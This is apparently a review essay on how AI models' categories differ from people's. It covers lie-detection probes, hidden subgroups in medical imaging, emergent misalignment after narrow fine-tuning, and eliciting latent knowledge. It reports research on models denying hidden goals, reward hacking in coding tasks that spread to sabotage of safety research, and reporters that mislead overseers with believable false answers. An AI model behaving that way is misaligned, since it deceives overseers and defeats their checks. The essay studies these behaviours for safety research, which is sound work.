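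More varied training data may solve much of the problem. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games, answers given under pressure and false reports about tool use. Probes trained on more of these transcripts were steadily better at detecting agents secretly pursuing a second task, and the improvement had not levelled off at about 153,000 examples. The probes also detected false statements on politically sensitive topics, with AUCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model with the lowest AUC may not have believed it had the goal when it denied it.

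This is the best evidence that one detector can recognise kinds of lying it was not trained on. But the detector for hidden goals was a small network that took input from several layers and many words at once, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues also targeted only false statements that the model believes to be false, rather than deception in general. Their definition excludes true but misleading answers, which many people would call deceptive.

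Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best result on any of their four tests. However, they used only 1,000 examples of these lies, while the largest set in *Telling FIBS* was about 150 times that size.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Medical researchers had already met this problem in a setting where they could check which cases a detector missed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those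 without.

In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors already knew. The network was worst at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal. Like the image classifiers that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, it seems to have relied to some extent on a category that only partly overlaps with the intended one.

A model can also do badly on a subgroup because the cases in it are rare or hard to see. Another network in the same study detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643, so they had little effect on the overall figure. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a model for breast X-rays was more likely to miss abnormalities that distort the structure of breast tissue, even after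 accounting for breast density, race and age.

Later work showed that hidden subgroups can explain why a model performs differently across groups that hospitals do record. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a detector for collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women. When the researchers balanced the data by chest drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A comparison by sex alone would not have shown that chest drains accounted for much of the gap.

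The problem may be smaller in newer models, but this is hard to establish. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained probes on a medical image-text model and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they compared sick patients with drains to healthy ones with drains, and within that group a drain cannot help a model identify the sick patients. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores drains. Some of the drain labels were also wrong, as three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain but were labeled as having none.

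### Finer labels, more detectors or separate results

Developers can label the kinds separately, train a detector for each, or report results for each. The table applies several options to the two kinds of deception in the invented example.

| Option | Familiar kind detected | Other kind detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 95% | 30% | 1% |
| Original probe with a lower threshold | Almost 100% | 95% | 44% |
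| One probe midway between the kinds | 86% | 86% | 1% |
| Two probes, each with 1% false alarms | At least 95% | At least 95% | Up to 2% |
| Two probes, each with 0.5% false alarms | At least 92% | At least 92% | Up to 1% |

Lowering the threshold requires no new data, but in this example the detector would then flag almost half of honest responses. The other options require labelled examples of both kinds.

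Finer labels do not raise the false-alarm rate by themselves, and they let developers add examples of neglected kinds to the training data. Their main drawback is that they take experts' time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that experts can label only the subgroups they think of, and that new treatments can make a list of subgroups out of date. With deception, even getting examples can be hard. Luikham planned to study distortion as well as fabrication and omission, but could not get the model to distort facts often enough without instructions. Cooney and colleagues had to check each trained model's written reasoning for signs that it believed the opposite of what it said.

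Several detectors can each target a different kind of deception, but their false alarms add up. Sixteen probes with 1% false alarms each could together flag up to 16% of honest responses. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the sixteen probes would raise up to 160 false alarms for every deceptive response, compared with about ten for a single probe. To keep the total at 1%, each probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. At that rate, a matched probe in the example would detect 78% of its own kind of deception instead of 95%. These figures assume that the probes never flag the same honest response. Probes with highly correlated scores, like many of those in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, would share many false alarms, but each added probe would also catch fewer deceptive responses that the others miss.

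Reporting results by subgroup leaves the detector and its false alarms unchanged, and requires finer labels only for the test set. But to estimate a detection rate of 30% to within about five percentage points, a tester needs roughly 320 deceptive responses of each kind, or about 5,000 for 16 kinds. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration expects results for relevant subgroups before it approves a medical product, which is possible only if the data record who belongs to each subgroup. These records are often incomplete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that missing group records also limit training methods that try to improve results for the worst-served group, since these methods usually need to know the groups.

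Software can search for subgroups that nobody has labelled. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that detected enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered the images using both vectors from a separate model and the classifier's own predictions. Most clusters had an accuracy of about 90%, but some were below 60%. Dividing patients by recorded details such as age, sex and other illnesses did not reveal groups with accuracy that low. The method needs little extra data because accuracy is calculated from the ordinary labels, but someone still has to work out what the images in a low-accuracy cluster have in common.

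A search can also miss important subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered a network's vectors and found that 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one. The same method found almost nothing useful in X-rays of bones and joints. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one likely reason. Training encourages networks to ignore variations irrelevant to the task, such as differences in how a scanner produces an image. If such a variation causes the errors, the network's vectors may not separate the affected images.

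False alarm rates should also be reported separately for different types of request. The standard probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* often flagged harmless fiction, so a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on ordinary requests could give many more for people who use the model to write stories.

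## Training effects that cross distinctions people draw

A deception detector can fail because the model represents in several ways what people call "deception". Models also merge things that people keep apart, in two ways. The model's representation may have lost the difference, so nothing later in the model can respond to it. Or the representation may still contain the difference, but training on one kind of case also changes the model's behaviour on the other.

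Training a model on one kind of request can change how it answers another, even when it represents the two differently. Suppose a model represents a coding request as (1, 1, 0) and a medical request as (1, 0, 1). The first number stands for what they share, such as being a request for help, and the other two stand for their subjects. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get its tendency to answer harmfully. Training it on a harmful answer to the coding request raises the weights in proportion to that request's numbers, say by 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The tendency then rises by 0.2 for the coding request and by 0.1 for the medical one, even though a probe could separate the two requests perfectly. The same arithmetic holds for small training steps in a large network if each request's numbers are how strongly each of the model's parameters affects the answer.

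### Differences that a model discards

Recognising things requires ignoring some differences, since a dog is still a dog in dim light. A network has excessive invariance if it also ignores differences that matter to people. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an image classifier that can run backwards, because its final vector keeps all the information in the image. To classify an image, it uses only 1,000 of the numbers in that vector, one per class. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

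Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. If every zebra in the training photographs has both stripes and hooves, the loss does not penalize a network that uses only the stripes and ignores the hooves.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested whether people ignore the same differences as networks do. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of a network. The researchers made each one by adjusting random noise until its activations matched the photograph's. All later stages then match too, so the network classifies the metamer as it does the photograph.

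Researchers made metamers for ten image networks and asked two groups, of 22 and 21 people, to sort them into 16 categories. People were less accurate with metamers from later stages, and close to chance (about 6%) at the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise to people, but the networks recognised them as well as the photographs.

Metamers that people fail to recognise are good evidence that networks ignore differences people rely on, but weak evidence that networks merge everyday categories. A network that classifies a patch of noise as a dog may still separate every real dog from every real cat. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise these metamers, so part of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

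Later studies found the same problem but suggest that it depends partly on how the images are generated. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, while those made to match several networks at once could look natural. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a different search method found images further from the original photograph than metamers are, yet other networks recognised these images far more often.

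Fixing one kind of invariance can worsen another. Of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training helped most but did not make networks match people, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). This training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. But Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that it also makes networks more likely to ignore small changes that do alter what an image shows, such as a stroke that turns a 1 into a 7.

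In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last word in a language model of standard design, before and after training. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. A language model therefore keeps some trace of almost every difference in its input, although the trace may be too weak or too mixed with other information for the model to use.

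### Boundaries that people dispute

People often disagree about whether a message is hate speech, and models might represent such a boundary less clearly than one people agree on. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared three pairs of classes, using 100 sentences per class. They computed a vector for each sentence and divided the average distance between classes by the average distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

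| Pair of classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful tweets and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Adding an instruction to classify each tweet as hateful or not did not make the separation any clearer.

Models can still encode the difference when the ratio is this close to 1. Suppose each vector has 1,500 independent numbers with the same spread, and hateful tweets differ from others in only one of them, by six standard deviations. The ratio is also 1.012 if the angles between vectors are measured from a point midway between the classes. Yet a probe that uses only the number that differs would be right 99.9% of the time. Ponde and colleagues accept that classification can still be possible when separation is weak.

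The comparison also does not show that the weak separation is related to human disagreement. The academic classes differ in subject, while all the tweets are about the 2020 US election, so an undisputed distinction within the tweets, such as whether the writer has already voted, might score just as low. Testing such a distinction would show whether disputed categories separate less well than undisputed ones.

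### Harmful answers from narrow training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples meant to change one thing about it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

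Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. They had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

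Betley and colleagues also trained some control models on secure code and others on the same flawed code in conversations where users asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither kind became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the flawed code alone did not explain the effect.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that this second control was less clean than it had seemed. They repeated the eight questions with cues from the training data. For models trained on the legitimate requests, the cue was a note about preparing class materials. They also tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string as the cue.

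| Model and training data | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o models trained on the legitimate requests gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue, so the result for that control varies between models.

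### Shared features inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first showed that fine-tuning the model on wrong advice about any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find which latents had become more active after fine-tuning. One of these responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

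Adding this latent's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. This is much stronger evidence of the latent's role in misalignment than its theme is. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give them, which also behave badly in other ways. The label "insecure code" gives people no reason to expect that training on the data would change a model's medical advice.

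Nadaf found related directions in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, before it had any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, removing the related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

Other evidence suggests that the shared features depend on the format of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3.1. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from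 4.5% to 15.3%. The studies used different models and different methods for finding directions, so it is unclear how widely a single feature explains the effect.

### Replications and limits

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, training could be stopped before the effect appeared but after the model had learned at least 90% of the task.

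In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 datasets and eight kinds of bad behaviour. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the largest possible rise, so it scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, although the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Model size made no clear difference. This does not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model had 70 billion parameters.

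The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but their average score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A short general test can therefore miss a change in one kind of behaviour.

The speed of recovery is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast recovery at first but traced most of it to differences in response length between the datasets. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

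### What spreading does not prove

A model can still distinguish flawed code from harmful advice even if training on insecure code changes its medical advice, as the three-number example shows. The mixtures of code and conversation provide direct evidence that models do make this kind of distinction. The GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code misbehaved in a quarter of answers with the coding cue and almost never without it, so they clearly distinguished the two situations.

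The distinction a model learns may seem strange to people. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. It had separated harmful recipes from harmless ones by the presence of fish, and it applied the same distinction to questions unrelated to recipes.

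Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior by degrees, with the effect fading as prompts get further from the training data instead of stopping at the edge of a merged category. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. Over 12 combinations of models and datasets, the further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. The correlation would be weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the prompts in small groups and chose the best layer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get misaligned answers.

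A better test of whether a model can distinguish two things is to train it on contrasting examples, such as flawed code and sound medical advice. If its medical advice stays sound across many wordings of the questions, including some that resemble the coding requests, the model can use the difference. If the advice keeps getting worse despite plenty of such examples, that would be evidence that the model treats the two as one category.

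### Character or similarity?

There are two main explanations for why the learning spreads. The first is that the model infers from the data what sort of character would write such answers, then behaves like that character elsewhere. The second is that fine-tuning changes weights that also affect the model's responses to similar prompts, and character plays no part.

Li and colleagues argue against the idea of a general evil character. When they simply told models to be evil, harmfulness did not vary consistently with distance from the fine-tuning data. This is evidence against a character that the model adopts everywhere, but the model could still have learned one that it adopts only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

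The best evidence for the character explanation comes from training data with no harmful answers, because similarity to such answers cannot explain the model's behaviour. In an experiment that Dubiński and colleagues revisited, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 harmless answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt used the same unusual format as the 90 answers, the model's answers identified it as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned.

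Nadaf's study comes closest to a direct comparison for code. At the first training step, in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code requested for teaching did. The difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. It did not appear in the answers after training, when the rates of misaligned answers were 1.8–5.2% for the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for the teaching version.

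An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the code identical and changing only what the dataset implies about its writer. One dataset would show the assistant knowingly hiding the flaw, and the other would show it trying to write secure code and failing, like a beginner. Researchers would check that both datasets lie equally close to the test questions in the original model's activation space, since even a short note can move them. They would then ask the trained models the questions, both plainly and in the style of each dataset. Hidden flaws should cause much more misalignment than honest mistakes if the model infers a character, and about the same amount if only similarity matters.

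### Describing the behaviour as permitted

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers, to train models on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned.

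Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a form of inoculation prompting that asks outright for the unwanted behaviour during training. The models then showed less of that behaviour when the request was absent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained this way cheated almost every time when asked to and almost never otherwise.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's result in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. One of their prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". With such prompts, models that learned to cheat were about as misaligned as models that never had. They cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

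They also tried to implant the same idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without documents or special prompts. A model's answers about a category are therefore a poor guide to how the effects of later training on that category will spread to other behavior.

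An inoculation prompt, which permits cheating during training, may protect a model from misalignment because cheating no longer suggests a bad character, or because the model ties what it learns to the prompt's unusual wording. The second explanation has some support, since Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts worded like the inoculation prompt can bring misalignment back, even if they mean the opposite. Training with an equally unusual prompt that grants no permission would help to separate the two explanations. If that prompt protected the model just as well, the permission itself would not matter.

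### Choosing training data

Developers often sort training data by subject and quality, for example as "coding" or "medical", and as "correct" or "incorrect". They cannot tell from these labels how far the effects of training will spread, so they have to test behaviour outside the subject of the data. They also need a fair comparison, such as the controls that Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers.

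People can also misjudge which training data will do the most harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurdly wrong advice. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona latent became more active when just 5% of the data was wrong, before any misaligned answers appeared, so checking it could give an earlier warning than questioning the model.

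When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment changed substantially and was always lower with the code version. Developers who mix harmful examples into training, for instance to teach a model to recognise security flaws, should therefore vary the format and subject of both the harmful and the harmless examples. Otherwise the model may learn to associate harm with a format such as Python or a subject such as fish. Developers should also test the model on prompts that share the training data's wording and format, because a model can pass every ordinary question and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

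## Communicating when people and models categorize differently

People use words for their own categories when they give a model instructions or ask it questions. If the model's categories differ, it may respond to something other than what they meant, and they may misunderstand its answers.

### Shared concepts and shared values

Much work on AI alignment tries to give AI systems human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts first, because values are about things that people distinguish. They give the example of a child and an adult sharing juice. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult may both want equal shares but disagree about whether the shares are equal, and talking about fairness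 will not settle a disagreement about quantity.

Two speakers can use the same word for different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a speaker of an unknown language point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three.

### Misreading a person's goals

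An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), applies the argument to programs that infer what people want from what they do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a person acts more or less optimally and looks for the goals that best explain their actions. By this reasoning, someone standing in a bike lane seems to want a bicycle to hit them, but they probably haven't noticed the lane.

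People simplify a situation before they plan, and the researchers call the simplified version a construal. Their program infers a person's construal $\tilde T$ together with their rewards $R$, which are how much they value each outcome, from the path $\zeta$ that they take:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely someone with those rewards and that construal would be to take the path. The second is how plausible that combination was before seeing the path. The standard method assumes that the person sees the situation exactly as it is, so it infers only $R$.

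In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she treats every building as an obstacle. In effect, she puts locked and unlocked buildings in one category, while the observing program distinguishes them.

Suppose the program observes three trips. On the first, Alice can reach both places by street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there. The table gives the probability of these three choices under each hypothesis.

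| Alice prefers | She knows about unlocked buildings | She does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| The restaurant | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the first column and infers with 90% confidence that Alice prefers the restaurant. A program that uses both columns, and starts with all four hypotheses equally likely, gives the bakery a probability of 83%.

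The same pattern appeared in simulations on small grids. Simulated walkers headed for one of two goals, and some did not know they could pass through notches in the obstacles. When a walker's preferred goal was behind such notches, the standard program confidently inferred the wrong goal, while the joint program inferred the right one. When walkers knew they could pass through the notches, the two programs did about equally well.

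Such mistakes can be serious. The researchers use a formula from earlier work to bound how much worse a program can do on the real task if it ignores construals. The bound is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the value of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small error about how a person sees the situation could matter a great deal in a long task. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be zero.

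To test whether people allow for construals, the researchers showed 100 participants the simulated walkers' paths and asked which goal each walker preferred. Participants were right 98–99% of the time in three scenarios and 70% of the time in the hard one, where the standard program had failed. Their average judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the standard program's, although each figure comes from only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this possibility when told about it, but not that they think of it themselves.

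The simulations were also easier than real life because the researchers decided in advance which feature a walker might overlook. A real city has countless such features, and the researchers accept that their simple model would not be enough there.

In this example, the successful program keeps its own distinction between locked and unlocked buildings while representing that Alice does not make it, so the two do not share the same concepts. The program infers her concepts and preferences at the same time, so "prerequisite" is too strong if it means that concepts have to match before a program can learn anything about values. The program does need an accurate idea of which distinctions the person is using.

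### What a coarse report leaves out

Differences in granularity also limit what people can learn from a model. Suppose a model that monitors a pump distinguishes eight equally common states but reports only "normal" or "faulty", each for four of the states. Identifying the state takes three bits, and each report supplies one. An engineer who reads "faulty" still can't tell which of four states the pump is in. If the model reported "faulty" for only one of the eight states, its reports would supply even less information, 0.54 bits on average.

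The model could output a longer description. Three terms with two options each, such as "faulty, rough, intermittent", give eight combinations, enough to name every state. But the engineer receives all three bits only if she knows which state each combination refers to. If she understands "faulty" and "intermittent" but not what "rough" refers to, she receives two. More words that she doesn't understand will not help. She could learn the distinction by listening to recordings of rough and smooth faults, but then it would no longer be a difference between her categories and the model's.

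Long descriptions work for categories that combine distinctions people already make, but they take effort. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words. But they point out that describing a house every time would be more awkward than saying "house", and that the short word easily forms others, such as "houseboat". A short word is therefore most useful for a category that comes up often when people and models communicate.

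### Reports that match what people believe

A model that has learned to say what people would believe can also give false reports that they cannot detect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what a security camera will show. People choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its activations.

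The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use these activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms, while the other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

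| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | "No" | "Yes" | No |

Training cannot distinguish between reporters that give the same answers on every training case. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator has an advantage because it copies their mistakes.

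Translation may be simple if the predictor's categories are just finer than people's. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, and the reporter could then check whether the diamond is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy internal categories that people would not recognise as finer or coarser versions of their own.

They considered several ways to make training favour the translator and found a possible failure for each.

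- Training could penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But with a large enough predictor, translation could be more complicated still.
- Training could penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, since the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But imitating people may take little computation on the training cases. They saw more hope for this idea, if someone could design suitable training cases.
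- AI assistants could help people understand harder cases and label them correctly. But the predictor's training may discover things much faster than people can, even with such help, so some tricks would still fool them.

These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how likely failure is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

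Researchers could test a reporter by hiding information from the people who label its training data. The labellers would see only the camera's video, while a second sensor recorded whether the diamond was really there. If the reporter repeats the labellers' mistakes on new cases where the video is misleading, it is behaving like a simulator. If it gets those cases right, it has passed the test for tricks that the second sensor can detect, but other tricks might still fool it.

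### Whether human concepts have counterparts in models

A direct translator is possible only if human concepts correspond to something in the model. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that most of them do. It holds that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that many kinds of mind and machine will arrive at roughly the same concepts. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a turning gear. You can work out the gear's speed from any small patch of its metal and then predict how the other patches will move. Anything that has to predict how gears move would therefore benefit from a concept of rotation speed.

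*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one system can be sure that its concept will translate into another's. Suppose each pair of socks in a drawer is either red or blue, and each sock has its own random pattern of wear. Alice describes a pair by its colour. She can learn the colour from either sock, and once she knows it, seeing one sock doesn't help her predict anything else about the other.

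- Redundancy: either sock alone is enough to tell you the colour.
- Mediation: once you know the colour, seeing one sock tells you nothing more about the other.

Bob predicts the socks as well as Alice does, but may describe the pairs differently. The only requirement is that his concept also accounts for everything the two socks have in common. That includes colour, so his concept must determine the colour. Bob might divide pairs by both colour and the wear on the left sock, but Alice can recover her two colours by merging his categories.

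In the notation used earlier, if A is Alice's category for a pair and B is Bob's, then H(A|B) = 0. If the two properties only nearly hold, H(A|B) is still close to zero. If Alice is a person and Bob is a model, the model may split her categories but will not merge them. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only concepts with both properties have this guarantee. Bob could use a full description of either sock as his concept, so Alice's concept translates in every case only if each sock alone reveals it.

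Many useful concepts either explain everything two sets of data have in common or can be determined from either set alone, but not both. For example, a biased coin's exact chance of landing heads explains why two batches of 1,000 flips resemble each other, but it can't be determined exactly from either batch. Either batch is usually enough to tell whether heads or tails is more likely, but this coarser fact doesn't explain everything the batches have in common.

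The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into separate observations. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's earlier work, objected that the definitions depended on this division and that there had been few experiments. *Abstractions are not Natural* also disputes the hypothesis, arguing that which abstractions seem natural depends on the observer. This objection seems strongest for categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a fire. A model with different purposes has little reason to form the same categories.

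The evidence that models and people converge is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that a program that had never seen a human game came to represent many human chess concepts. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but as described earlier, vision and language models agree much less on fine distinctions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between people and machines to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. These views are compatible if machines learn most ordinary human concepts and then add others of their own.

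Even a perfect natural abstraction would not solve the diamond problem. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it or whether training will produce it rather than a human simulator.

### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving new words to concepts that only people or only models have. A language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word it reads. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma, used it in ordinary requests, and paired each request with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, Gemma behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

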